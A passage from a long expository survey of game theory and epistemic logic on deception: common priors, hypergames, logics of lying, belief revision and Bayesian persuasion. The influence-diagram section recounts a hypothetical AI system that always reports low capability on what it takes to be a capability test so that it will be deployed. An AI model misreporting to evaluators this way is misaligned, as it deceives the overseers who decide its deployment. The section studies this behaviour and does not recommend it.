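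Several people found this result independently. Morris recalls proving it in his 1991 thesis, "foolishly" attaching little importance to it, and putting it in an appendix to *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994). He adds that it was already implicit in Nau and McCardle's argument about outside observers. In *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (2000), Feinberg extended the result to infinite sets of states under a technical condition called compactness, and showed by example that the condition is necessary.

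The test requires that agents can bet on anything, including one another's types. Morris shows that if they can bet only on the facts, the absence of acceptable bets implies a weaker form of consistency. A bet that depends on private information also requires agents to reveal it honestly, which rules out more bets. Rivals who never bet against each other may therefore have very different priors.

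*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet, 1996) gives a second test, which involves no betting. A sequence starts with Bob's probability for the event, followed by Ann's expectation of it, then Bob's expectation of that, and so on. In state a, the sequence runs 1/3, 1/3, 4/9, 4/9, 13/27 and approaches 1/2. If the sequence starts with Ann's probability, it is 1/2 throughout. If repeatedly taking expectations in this way can connect all the states, a common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity, all such sequences approach the same value, whoever comes first. The two agents with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 fail this test because one sequence stays at 0.7 and the other at 0.3.

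### Deception under a common prior

A common prior allows deception, but it requires the deceiver and the target to agree on how often deception occurs. Suppose the buyer in the trading game believes that 20% of sellers with bad items call them good and the rest admit the truth. On hearing "good", the buyer calculates that the item is good with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14), or about 0.68, and buys. If the 20% figure is right, about a third of the items bought this way are bad, but the buyer still gains 0.36 per purchase on average, as it expected.

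If every seller in fact lies, the buyer loses 0.4 per purchase. Sellers who know this hold a different view of the market from the buyer, which a common prior does not allow. They would also be willing to bet with the buyer on how many bad items are called "good". Buyers and sellers could share the same mistaken figure, but then the sellers could not plan to profit from the mistake, because they would be making it too.

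A theorist who assumes a common prior leaves out any fraud that works because the fraudster knows the victim underestimates how often people lie. An agent that assumes its rivals share its prior overlooks the same kind of fraud. It can expect them to lie as often as it considers normal, but it cannot suspect that they know its estimate is wrong.

### Does the assumption make sense?

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann reports Harsanyi's argument for the assumption, which is that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, so any difference must come from their information. Aumann concedes that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He replies that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, such as those that the psychologists Amos Tversky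 and Daniel Kahneman had documented.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their probabilities. Savage's theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person and does not require two people's probabilities to agree. Morris thinks the strongest argument against common priors may be that they make public disagreement impossible, even though apparently rational people disagree in public all the time.

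*A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (Gul, 1998) makes a different kind of criticism, about what the assumption means. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) describes the objection, raised by Gul and others, that it is unclear what a "prior" refers to if a model begins with the players' present beliefs and there was no earlier stage. Card players can remember a time before the deal when they all had the same information, but two firms or two governments usually cannot.

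Aumann answered in the same journal issue with *Common Priors: A Reply to Gul*. The betting test is the best support for his side of the argument. Feinberg, who was Aumann's student, set out to describe the common prior using only what agents know and believe now. On that reading, the assumption means that the agents' present beliefs leave no bet that all of them would commonly expect to win, and it involves no claim about the past. This settles what the assumption means, but it does not answer Morris's objection.

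A more practical defence of the assumption is that without it a theorist could explain any behaviour. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this and looks for results that hold when priors differ. One is that nearly common priors have nearly the same effect as common ones. The closer the priors, the smaller the gain that all the agents can commonly expect from a bet of a given size. A similar result relaxes common knowledge. If people with a common prior are almost sure of each other's probabilities, almost sure that the others are almost sure, and so on, their probabilities can differ only slightly.

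The assumption is also less restrictive for agents who reason to only a few levels of belief. For any finite model in which the agents' priors differ but rule out the same states, and for any number of levels, there is another model with a common prior in which the agents have the same beliefs up to that level as in the first. Agreement and the absence of betting therefore depend on levels of belief that no real agent reaches.

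### Programs that keep the common prior

Card games suit the assumption well, because everyone knows the deck and nobody has seen a card before the deal. ReBeL, a program that Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook presented in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), relies on this. They imagine a poker game in which players cannot see their own cards. Each player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with every possible hand, and a referee who sees the cards acts for them. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to work out the same probabilities for each player's hand. Brown and colleagues call these probabilities, together with the public facts of the game, a public belief state. A program can search ahead from this state much as a chess program searches from a position on the board. ReBeL used this method to beat strong human players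 at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

The calculation requires knowing the players' strategies as well as the deck. Suppose the pot holds 2 and an opponent, equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, may bet 1 more. In equilibrium, the opponent bets every winning hand and one losing hand in three. After a bet, the public belief therefore gives the opponent a 3/4 chance of having a winning hand, and the program calls two times in three. If the opponent secretly bluffs with every losing hand, the public belief is wrong because the true chance is 1/2. The program still takes an average of 2/3 from each pot, because its rate of calling makes bluffing and giving up equally good for the opponent. If it had known about the extra bluffs, it would have called every time and averaged 1.

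ReBeL's mistaken belief is harmless here because equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't extend to negotiations or games with more players. Student of Games (Schmid and colleagues, 2023) later applied search over public beliefs to chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. In Stratego, each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, so there are far too many possible arrangements for a program to list with their probabilities. DeepNash (2022) reached expert level at Stratego without searching during play.

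### Influence diagrams without a common prior

The influence diagrams of Foxabbott and colleagues let agents hold beliefs that no common prior could produce. Their example, described earlier, is the AI system that mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities. The model contains two situations: the real one, R, and the imagined one, M, in which everyone takes the test to be about capabilities. A common prior p would have to satisfy

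p(S′) = Σ Pᵢ(S′ | S) × p(S), summing over situations S, for every agent i and every situation S′.

Pᵢ(S′ | S) is the probability that agent i gives to S′ when the true situation is S. The AI system is certain of M in both situations, so a common prior p must satisfy p(M) = p(R) + p(M), which means p(R) = 0. A human who updated this prior by conditioning could never become certain of R, but the human in the example is certain of it. Morris's version of the betting test, which counts any bet that somebody expects to win and nobody expects to lose, gives the same result. The system would promise to pay the human any amount if R turned out to be true, and ask for nothing in return, because it is sure it will never have to pay.

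Nash equilibrium works poorly here. The human gives M probability 0, so it costs the human nothing to have a random plan for M, and the definition allows this. But the AI system thinks M is real and that the human is rational, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour. Foxabbott and colleagues instead work upwards from the innermost belief. They suppose that, in the system's view, the human expects honest reports:

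1. The human whom the system imagines would deploy it only after a report of low capability.
2. The system therefore always reports "low" and expects to be deployed every time.
3. The real human foresees this, checks the system's actual capability, and deploys it only when the report is true.

The system expects a payoff of 1 but averages 0.8, because capability is high one time in ten. Each step is a best response to the beliefs at that level, so the method preserves rationality without requiring a common prior. It still needs a starting guess about the innermost level.

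Foxabbott and colleagues also note, citing a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, that combinations of beliefs with a common prior have measure zero among all possible combinations. A combination picked at random would therefore almost never have a common prior, but agents who have learned from the same evidence do not pick their beliefs at random.

### Hypergames

Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977. In a hypergame, each player can see a different game. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) classifies hypergames by level. At level 0, everyone sees the true game. At level 1, players may misperceive the game and assume that others see it as they do. At level 2, each player also has a view of how the others see it.

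Trencsenyi's main case is the fall of France in 1940, using rankings from a study by Bennett and Dando. Higher numbers are better, and Germany's come first:

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks in the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
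| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The French command thought the Ardennes impassable for a major attack, so it left the last row and column out of the game. In the remaining game, Germany does better in the north whatever France does, and France's best reply is to reinforce the north. The French plan was therefore rational in the game France believed it was playing.

The full table does not explain the German plan, because its equilibrium has Germany attacking in the north while France is ready to counter-attack in the Ardennes. Trencsenyi wrote a program that searches for views of the game that would justify what each side did. It looks for a weak equilibrium, in which each player's action belongs to some Nash equilibrium of the game that player sees. A strong equilibrium, in which the whole outcome is a Nash equilibrium of every player's game, is impossible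 because the French game has no Ardennes attack. The program found only one German view that fits, in which Germany is sure that France will reinforce the north. This makes the Ardennes attack worth 5 instead of 3 or 2. The result matches Bennett and Dando's suggestion that the Germans had intelligence about the French plan.

For this to work, Germany only had to avoid alerting France to an option that France had overlooked, and no one had to plant a false belief. A model with a common prior cannot represent Germany's advantage, because if France gave the attack probability 0, Germany would too.

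This freedom makes the predictions of hypergames weaker. Trencsenyi also used the program to justify mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. When players were allowed to care about each other's payoffs, and to hold beliefs about whether the other cares, the program found four suitable views of the game for each player, which combine into 16 level-2 hypergames. An observer who saw two players cooperate could not tell which of the 16 was true, or what either player would do if the payoffs changed.

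## Truth, consistency and introspection when others may lie

Besides a common prior, Aumann's model assumes that the true state always lies in the cell a person has learned, so nobody in the model can be certain of something false. The French command broke this rule in 1940 when it left the Ardennes attack out of its game. Whether agents should have to satisfy the rule is a question for the logic of belief, which treats a claim as believed or not believed, without degrees of probability.

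### Possible worlds and four axioms

Logicians describe beliefs with a set of possible worlds, each of which settles all the relevant facts. In each world, an agent considers some of the worlds possible, and it believes a claim if the claim is true in all of those worlds. A buyer who thinks an item might be good or might be bad therefore believes neither claim.

Each rule on belief corresponds to a condition on these worlds. The table gives the four main axioms, with B for "believes" and K for "knows":

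| Axiom | Symbols | In words | Condition on the worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, consistency | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | An agent does not believe both a claim and its opposite | The agent always considers at least one world possible |
| 4, positive introspection | Bφ → BBφ | If it believes something, it believes that it does | In each world it considers possible, it would consider no further worlds possible |
| 5, negative introspection | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If it does not believe something, it believes that it does not | In each world it considers possible, it would still consider all of them possible |
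| T, truth | Kφ → φ | Whatever it knows is true | The actual world is among those it considers possible |

Belief normally has to satisfy axioms D (consistency), 4 (positive introspection) and 5 (negative introspection), and knowledge also has to satisfy T (truth). Adding T divides the possible worlds into cells, as in Aumann's partitions.

Possible-worlds models also assume logical omniscience. An agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its beliefs, because these hold in every world where its beliefs are true. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, call this unrealistic but keep it, as most work in the field does. They also point out that each agent takes the others to reason by the same logic, so no agent can believe that another has contradictory beliefs. Because of omniscience, the models can't represent some kinds of fraud.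 For example, a contract whose clauses are all true but together guarantee the signer a loss could not trap an omniscient reader, who would deduce the loss from the clauses.

### What a lie does to the axioms

Suppose a buyer has no view about an item, and a trusted seller who knows it is bad says "good". The buyer then rules out the world in which the item is bad, which is the actual world. The buyer's belief is now false, so it no longer satisfies T, but it is still consistent and introspective. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) models such a lie by removing, for the listener only, the worlds in which the speaker does not believe the statement. The seller still believes that the item is bad. The buyer believes that it is good, that the seller thinks so too, and that this is common belief between them.

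A lie can also destroy consistency. Suppose the buyer has already come to believe that the item is bad, and still trusts the seller completely:

1. The buyer considers only the bad world possible.
2. The seller says "good", and the buyer rules out every world in which the item is not good.
3. No world is left.
4. The buyer believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. With no worlds left, nothing can count against any claim, so the buyer believes that the item is good, that it is bad, and everything else besides.

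Axioms 4 and 5 still hold, though only trivially, because the buyer now believes every claim about its own beliefs. But it believes both that buying is better than declining and that declining is better than buying, so its beliefs can no longer guide its choice. A rival can put a fully trusting agent in this state by contradicting anything the agent believes. The message need not be a lie, since in van Ditmarsch's example the announcement is true and the agent's earlier belief was false.

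Introspection affects which lies an agent can believe. If a seller tells a buyer who has no view of the item "you believe it is good", the buyer knows by axiom 5 that it has no such belief, so it cannot accept the statement without contradiction. But the seller could say "either the item is good or you believe that it is". If the item is bad, this statement is false. A trusting buyer knows that it did not believe the item was good, so it concludes that the item is good. The buyer's new belief makes the seller's statement true. In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016) study lies that become true in this way.

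### A lie that pays

Van Ditmarsch uses an old number riddle to show how a liar can gain from a listener's careful reasoning. Anne hears the number 2 whispered to her, and Bill hears 3. Both know that the numbers are non-negative whole numbers that differ by one. If they are honest, Anne says she does not know Bill's number, and then Bill says he does not know hers. Anne can then work out his number, and once she says so, he can work out hers.

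Suppose instead that Anne honestly says she does not know, and Bill lies by saying "I know your number":

1. Anne thinks that Bill has 1 or 3. If he had 3, he could not know her number.
2. If he had 1, he would at first have thought that she had 0 or 2. Her admission would have ruled out 0, because with 0 she would have known that he had 1.
3. Anne therefore believes that Bill has 1, and says "I know your number". She is sincere but wrong.
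4. Bill thought that Anne had 2 or 4. With 4, she would have recognised his claim as a lie, so he learns that she has 2.

Bill now knows Anne's number. Anne has a false belief about his, although she made no error in logic and her beliefs are consistent. Bill's lie, like the seller's, has come true.

If Anne had opened with "I know your number", Bill would have known she was lying, because he knew she had 2 or 4 and could not know his number with either. Anne could not have foreseen this, because as far as she knew, Bill might have had 1. He would then have believed her and concluded that she had 0.

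### Three kinds of listener

A claim is believable to an agent if the agent does not already believe the opposite. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three ways to treat an unbelievable claim. A credulous agent accepts it and becomes inconsistent. A sceptical agent ignores it and keeps its existing beliefs. A revising agent accepts it and gives up enough of its old beliefs to stay consistent. All three accept any believable claim, so none is protected against a believable lie. The sceptical agent checks claims only against its own beliefs and does not consider why the speaker might want to mislead it.

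The order in which messages arrive can therefore decide what the agent ends up believing. Suppose an item is bad, the buyer starts with no view, and it hears from both a lying seller and an honest inspector. The buyer ends up with these beliefs:

| Listener | Seller says "good", then inspector says "bad" | Inspector says "bad", then seller says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Everything | Everything |
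| Sceptical | Good | Bad |
| Revising | Bad | Good |

A liar should try to be the first to speak to a sceptical buyer and the last to speak to a revising one. The sceptical buyer stays consistent, but hearing the truth can never correct its false beliefs. The revising buyer can be corrected, but the next lie can mislead it again. Van Ditmarsch recalls the film *The Invention of Lying*, whose hero asserts something, denies it, then asserts it again, and his listeners believe him every time.

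A sceptical agent can still learn from a statement that it rejects. If Bill is sceptical and Anne opens with her lie, he still thinks that she has 2 or 4. But if she had 4, she would have known that he could not believe her, so her attempt gives him some reason to suspect that she has 2. To reach this conclusion, Bill has to consider what Anne hoped to achieve, which goes beyond the sceptic's rule.

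### Keeping worlds in reserve

To revise its beliefs, an agent needs alternatives to them. Plausibility models provide these by ranking the worlds that the agent has not ruled out for certain. The agent believes what is true in the most plausible of these worlds, and knows what is true in all of them. A buyer who believes that an item is bad still keeps the world where it is good, at a lower rank. When the seller says "good", the buyer can move the good world to the top without deleting the bad one. The buyer's beliefs stay consistent and can change again later. Game theorists need similar fallback beliefs for when a player makes a move to which the others gave probability zero.

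The ranking needs a source, and it determines which other beliefs the agent gives up along with the one the message contradicts. A deceiver who knows the ranking can therefore choose a lie to make the agent give up those other beliefs. The theory also becomes more complicated, because describing how beliefs change requires conditional beliefs (what the agent would believe if a given claim were true).

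The best-known theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes all its own logical consequences. It then sets conditions on K∗φ, the set that results from learning φ. One condition, called success, is that K∗φ includes φ, so the agent always accepts new information. Another is that K∗φ is consistent unless φ contradicts itself. The theory also favours keeping old beliefs where possible.

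The success postulate is reasonable if somebody has already checked the information. As van Ditmarsch notes, AGM leaves out the process that made the information acceptable. In a competitive setting, this process protects an agent from liars, and an agent that applies AGM directly to everything it hears will believe whatever the last speaker told it.

In 2001 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and three co-authors proposed credibility-limited revision, which drops the success condition. The agent has a set C of claims it considers credible. If φ belongs to C, the agent revises its beliefs as AGM requires; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. If C contains every claim that does not contradict itself, the agent behaves like AGM's. If C contains only claims compatible with the agent's existing beliefs, it behaves like van Ditmarsch's sceptic. Most useful choices of C lie between these extremes,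 so the agent accepts some surprising claims and rejects others.

The drawback is that someone must choose C, and the theory gives little guidance on how. A buyer that finds "bad" credible but not "good" would reach the right belief in both columns of the table, but it would also reject every honest seller of a good item and lose the same sales as a buyer who ignores messages. In its basic form, C also lists claims without their speakers, so the agent treats "good" the same way whether the seller or the inspector says it. A liar who knows which claims are in C can choose lies from among them. An agent that uses probabilities can avoid a sharp boundary by weighting each message according to who sent it and why.

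### The deceitful wise men

In the riddle with Anne and Bill, a false statement misled a listener whose beliefs stayed consistent. Rose (1985), in *Toward a Unified Model of Deception*, describes a case in which the listener had been warned. Rose starts from the wise-man puzzle, a standard test for models of belief. A king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of three advisers, tells them that at least one dot is white, and asks each in turn for the colour of his own. The first two say they do not know. The third reasons that if his own dot were black, the second would have known that his was white, because if both were black, the first would have seen two black dots and known his own colour. The third correctly answers "white".

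The king then replaces the first two advisers with deceivers and repaints the dots, giving the first and third men white dots and the second a black one. He warns the third man about the others, but the third man ignores him because nobody has ever lied to the king. The first man says "white" and the second says "black". The third reasons that the first could know his colour only by seeing two black dots, so his own dot must be black. The second man's answer seems to confirm this, since anyone who trusted the first man and saw a black dot on the third would conclude that his own was black too. The third man answers "black", and the king banishes him.

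His deduction was valid and his beliefs were consistent, so checking for consistency would not have helped. He had also assumed that the others believed what they said. The usual solution to the puzzle makes this assumption without comment. After each answer, it updates the model so that the speaker believes the answer and everyone believes that the speaker does.

Rose replaces this step with six rules, covering an honest and a dishonest speaker for each of the three possible answers. For example, someone who lies by saying "white" does not believe that his dot is white, and someone who lies by saying "I don't know" does believe that it is one colour or the other. Rose also supposes that everyone knows what the two deceivers are like. The first may or may not lie, and expects the same of others. The second always lies, but believes that everyone else is honest. The third man can now solve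 the puzzle:

1. If his own dot is black, the first man saw two black dots and was honest. If it is white, the first man could not have known his colour and was lying.
2. Suppose that it is black. The second man, who trusts the first, would then believe that his own dot was black.
3. But the second man always lies, so he would not have said "black". He did say it.
4. The third man's dot is therefore white, and the first man lied.

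This solution needs very detailed knowledge of the deceivers. A person who always lies can be as informative as one who never does, if the listener knows they always lie. But if the second man only sometimes lied, "black" could be his honest answer when the third man's dot is black, or a lie when it is white, and the third man could not tell which.

Rose's rules build on the computer scientist Kurt Konolige's deduction model of belief, which also weakens logical omniscience. An agent in this model believes what it can derive with its own rules, and it may miss consequences because it has left out a rule it thought irrelevant. It can be naive about deception either because it leaves out the rules about lying or because it has them but believes that nobody lies, as the second man does.

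A listener can also state its assumption of honesty explicitly and examine its parts. Sakama and colleagues describe a condition for "cautious trust" from work by Liau. An agent trusts a speaker about a claim if it believes that the speaker is honest (would make the claim only if they believed it) and competent (would believe the claim only if it were true). Anne's final statement in the riddle met the honesty condition but not the competence condition, because she sincerely believed something false.

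### What a dishonest speaker must believe

Sakama and colleagues add operators for intention (I) and communication (C) to the logic of belief, and use them to define several kinds of dishonesty. When a lies to b that p, for instance,

C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p.

That is, a tells b that p, believes p to be false, and intends b to believe it. The other definitions combine the same elements:

| Act | What the speaker says | What the speaker believes | What the speaker intends |
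|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere statement | p | p is true | Nothing further required |
| Lie | p | p is false | The listener believes p |
| Bullshit | p | Neither that p is true nor that it is false | Nothing further required |
| Withholding information | Does not say p | p is true | The listener does not believe p |
| Half-truth | p, but not that q is false | p is true, q is false, and the listener will infer q from p | The listener believes p and q |

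In Caminada's earlier account, the liar knows that the statement is false, so by axiom T every lie is false. Under the later definition, a seller who wrongly thinks an item is bad and calls it good is lying, even though the statement is true. The buyer ends up with a true belief, so the lie does not deceive the buyer about the item.

Introspection makes it impossible to bullshit about one's own beliefs. If a seller who has never looked at an item says "I believe it is good", the statement is false, and by axiom 5 the seller is aware of having no such belief. If the seller also intends to convince the buyer, the statement is a lie, whereas a plain "it is good" would be bullshit.

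Some lies aim at the listener's higher-order beliefs. In an example that Sakama and colleagues take from the philosopher James Mahon, a crime boss has discovered that one of his men is an undercover agent, without the agent realising. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The agent knows this is false, but the boss wants him to think that the boss believes it. To cover this case, the definition has to replace I_a B_b p with I_a B_b B_a p. An agent that checks only whether a statement is true would correctly reject this one and could still be deceived about what the boss believes.

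A check for truth also misses half-truths. John tells Mary, whom he hopes to marry, that he has a permanent job, but not that his employer is nearly bankrupt. She concludes that he will have a steady income. Caminada explains that this works because people draw conclusions that hold only by default. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird, but not that Tweety is a penguin, will probably infer that Tweety can fly. In classical logic, leaving out a fact can only make the listener miss conclusions, but with default reasoning it can lead the listener to false ones.

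Sakama and colleagues propose that dishonest agents should prefer half-truths to withholding information, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lies, whenever the milder act would work. If agents follow this order, a listener who catches an agent in a half-truth may still trust it not to lie, while an agent caught lying deserves no trust. The rule is convenient for the listener, but a rival has little reason to follow it when it would gain more by lying.

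A speaker's incentives may be a better guide to the kind of dishonesty to expect. In Caminada's example, a financial adviser who earns commission wants clients to buy particular products, and so has a reason to lie or, more likely, to mislead them with selected truths. An adviser paid by the hour does not care which product they buy but wants to seem knowledgeable without doing the work to become so, which encourages bullshit. Caminada suggests that clients test an adviser on a small part of the subject they know well, and judge the rest of the advice by the result. The adviser's best response is to find out what clients are likely to know and be well informed about that.

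## Updating on what an interested party says

A buyer that reasons with probabilities does not have to accept the seller's "good" outright or reject it outright. It can estimate how many sellers lie and discount the message accordingly. Suppose the buyer thinks that a share h of sellers always tell the truth and that the rest call every item good. If a seller's honesty has nothing to do with the quality of its item, Bayes' rule gives

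P(item is good | "good") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − h)).

The first term in the denominator covers good items, which every seller calls good. The second covers bad items held by dishonest sellers. Buying is worthwhile if the result is at least 1/2. This requires 0.7(1 − h) ≤ 0.3, so the buyer buys if h ≥ 4/7. Only an honest seller says "bad", and the buyer then declines.

With h = 0.8, the buyer's belief after "good" is about 0.68, as in the earlier example where it expected a fifth of bad sellers to lie, so it buys. Its average payoff per encounter is then 0.3 − 0.7(1 − g), where g is the true share of bad sellers who are honest. This is 0.16 if g is also 0.8, but −0.4 if no bad seller is honest. The estimate h does not appear in the formula because it affects only whether the buyer buys.

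### How far a known strategy can persuade

A buyer who knows how the seller decides what to say is much better protected. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge, using the same numbers as the trading game. The prosecutor and the judge both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the outcome in full.

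Whatever the investigation, the judge's possible beliefs afterwards must average to her prior, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility:

Σ τ(μ) × μ = μ₀.

Here μ₀ is the prior, μ is a belief that the judge might end up with, and τ(μ) is the probability that she ends up with it. Each term in the sum is the probability that she reaches that belief and the defendant is guilty, so the terms add up to the prior probability of guilt. In the trading game with h = 0.8, the buyer expects to hear "good" 44% of the time and "bad" 56% of the time, and would move to 0.68 after "good" and 0 after "bad". The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how often the buyer expects each, is 0.3.

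This condition limits how often a seller can make a sale. Let s be the probability of a sale. The buyer's belief is at least 0.5 when it buys and at least 0 when it declines, so its average belief is at least 0.5s. That average must equal 0.3, so s is at most 0.6.

A seller who can commit to a reporting rule can reach this limit by promising to call every good item good and to call a bad item good with probability 3/7. When the buyer hears "good", the probability they assign to the item being good is exactly 1/2, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. In their example, a judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. With a fully informative investigation, she would have convicted only 30%.

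The limit can also be read from a graph, a method that extends to other games. The graph of the seller's chance of a sale against the buyer's belief is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve that never falls below this step rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the height of this curve at the prior is the highest chance of a sale that any reporting rule can achieve. At a prior of 0.3, the height is 0.6.

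Under the rule that benefits the seller most, the buyer never misses a good item, but half of what it buys is bad. The buyer breaks even on average, as it would if it ignored the seller, so the seller gets all the benefit of communication.

That protection depends on the buyer's model of the seller, which the buyer uses to calculate τ. If the buyer assumes h = 0.8 but every seller says "good", its belief rises to 0.68 in every encounter, so its average belief is also 0.68 and sellers make a sale every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the receiver observes the sender's reporting rule and that the sender cannot distort or hide the result. The surveys of persuasion research by Kamenica (2019) and Little (2023) cover only receivers who understand how the sender produces its messages. A judge may well understand how a forensic test works, but a buyer dealing with a stranger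 knows much less about how the stranger decides what to say.

Buyers who meet many sellers, unlike those who trade only once, can check their model without inspecting any items. With h = 0.8, the chance of hearing "good" ten times in a row is about 1 in 3,700, so a buyer who hears this should revise its estimate.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender and receiver share a prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops this assumption. In the trading game, suppose the seller thinks that half of all items are good while the buyer still thinks 30% are. The seller can still lie about at most 3/7 of bad items, but it now expects to sell 71% of the time, and it will if its view of the items is right.

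### Messages that cost nothing

Few sellers can bind themselves to a reporting rule. One that had promised to admit to 4/7 of its bad items would be tempted to call the next one good as well. Game theorists call messages cheap talk when, as Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, put it, they have no direct effect on payoffs. In the trading game, cheap talk achieves nothing in equilibrium:

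1. If one message gives a better chance of a sale than another, every seller sends the better one, whether its item is good or bad.
2. All the messages that sellers actually send must therefore give the same chance of a sale.
3. The buyer's beliefs after these messages average 0.3, so at least one message leaves its belief at 0.3 or lower, and it declines.
4. The buyer therefore declines after every message.

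Messages could still move the buyer's belief slightly, say to 0.2 or 0.4, but not enough to change its decision. Sellers of good items suffer from this as much as the buyer does, because they cannot convince the buyer that their items are good.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) founded this theory in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They study a sender and a receiver whose interests partly agree. The sender knows a number, and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible numbers into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true number. In a corrigendum, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but they confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

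Suppose a sender sees a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and reports on it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, the sender wants it to be 0.1 higher, and each loses the square of the distance from their ideal. Exact reports would not last, because a sender who saw 0.3 would claim 0.4, a receiver who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the sender would then claim 0.5. But the sender can truthfully report whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver then chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Senders who see lower numbers prefer the lower action and those who see higher numbers prefer the higher one, so none of them gains by lying.

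The more the two sides' interests differ, the vaguer the messages have to be. If the sender wanted the action to be at least 0.25 higher than the receiver did, the messages would convey no information. If the gap were less than 1/12, they could distinguish three intervals. A receiver can therefore trust a vague statement from a moderately biased source while disbelieving a precise one.

Lying may also carry a penalty, such as a fine, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. Kartik studies this case in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Suppose a sale is worth 1 to the seller and the penalty for a lie is 0.4. In equilibrium, sellers call 3/7 of bad items good, and the buyer buys 40% of the time after hearing "good". Both sides are willing to randomise because the buyer's belief that the item is good is exactly 1/2, and a 40% chance of a sale offsets the seller's penalty for lying.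 Sellers of good items now make some sales, though the buyer still earns nothing on average. If the penalty is more than 1, nobody lies. The honest sellers in the formula for h can be understood as those whose penalty for lying is greater than the value of a sale.

### Silence as bad news

In other situations, the sender can withhold a fact but cannot misstate it. For example, a company might not publish an inspection result, but forging one would be too dangerous. Kartik traces the theory of this case to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

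Suppose an inspector has issued a certificate grading an item from 1 to 5, with all grades equally likely. The seller can show the certificate or say nothing, and wants the buyer's estimate of the grade to be as high as possible.

1. If no seller shows a certificate, the buyer estimates 3. Sellers with grades 4 and 5 do better by showing theirs.
2. Silence now means a grade of 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer estimates 2. Sellers with grade 3 show their certificates.
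3. Silence now means 1 or 2, and the buyer estimates 1.5. Sellers with grade 2 show their certificates.
4. Only sellers with grade 1 have nothing to gain from showing theirs, so the buyer treats silence as a 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. It implies that the buyer should assume the worst about anything the seller could have shown but did not. This rule also protects against the half-truth in Caminada's example, where John tells Mary about his permanent job but not his employer's finances. If Mary thinks John knows about the finances and would mention them if they were good, she should take his silence as a warning.

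Unravelling requires that the seller has the evidence, can show it at no cost, and knows that the buyer knows both. If some sellers have lost their certificates, silence is a weaker sign of a bad item, and a buyer who always assumes the worst will underestimate some good ones. A rival could exploit such a buyer by stopping a competitor from getting a certificate, since the buyer would then assume that the competitor's item is bad.

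### Senders and receivers in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on people. A sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message to a receiver, who chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the sender's number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice was higher by a set amount, which Cai and Wang varied. In theory, a difference of 4 is enough to make messages worthless, because a sender who saw 1 would want the receiver to choose 5, one who saw 3 would want 7, and all the others would want 9.

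As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when their interests were further from the receivers'. But they revealed more than they would even in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in that equilibrium. Average payoffs for both sides were very close to the prediction. The receivers' extra trust did them little harm on average because senders were also more truthful.

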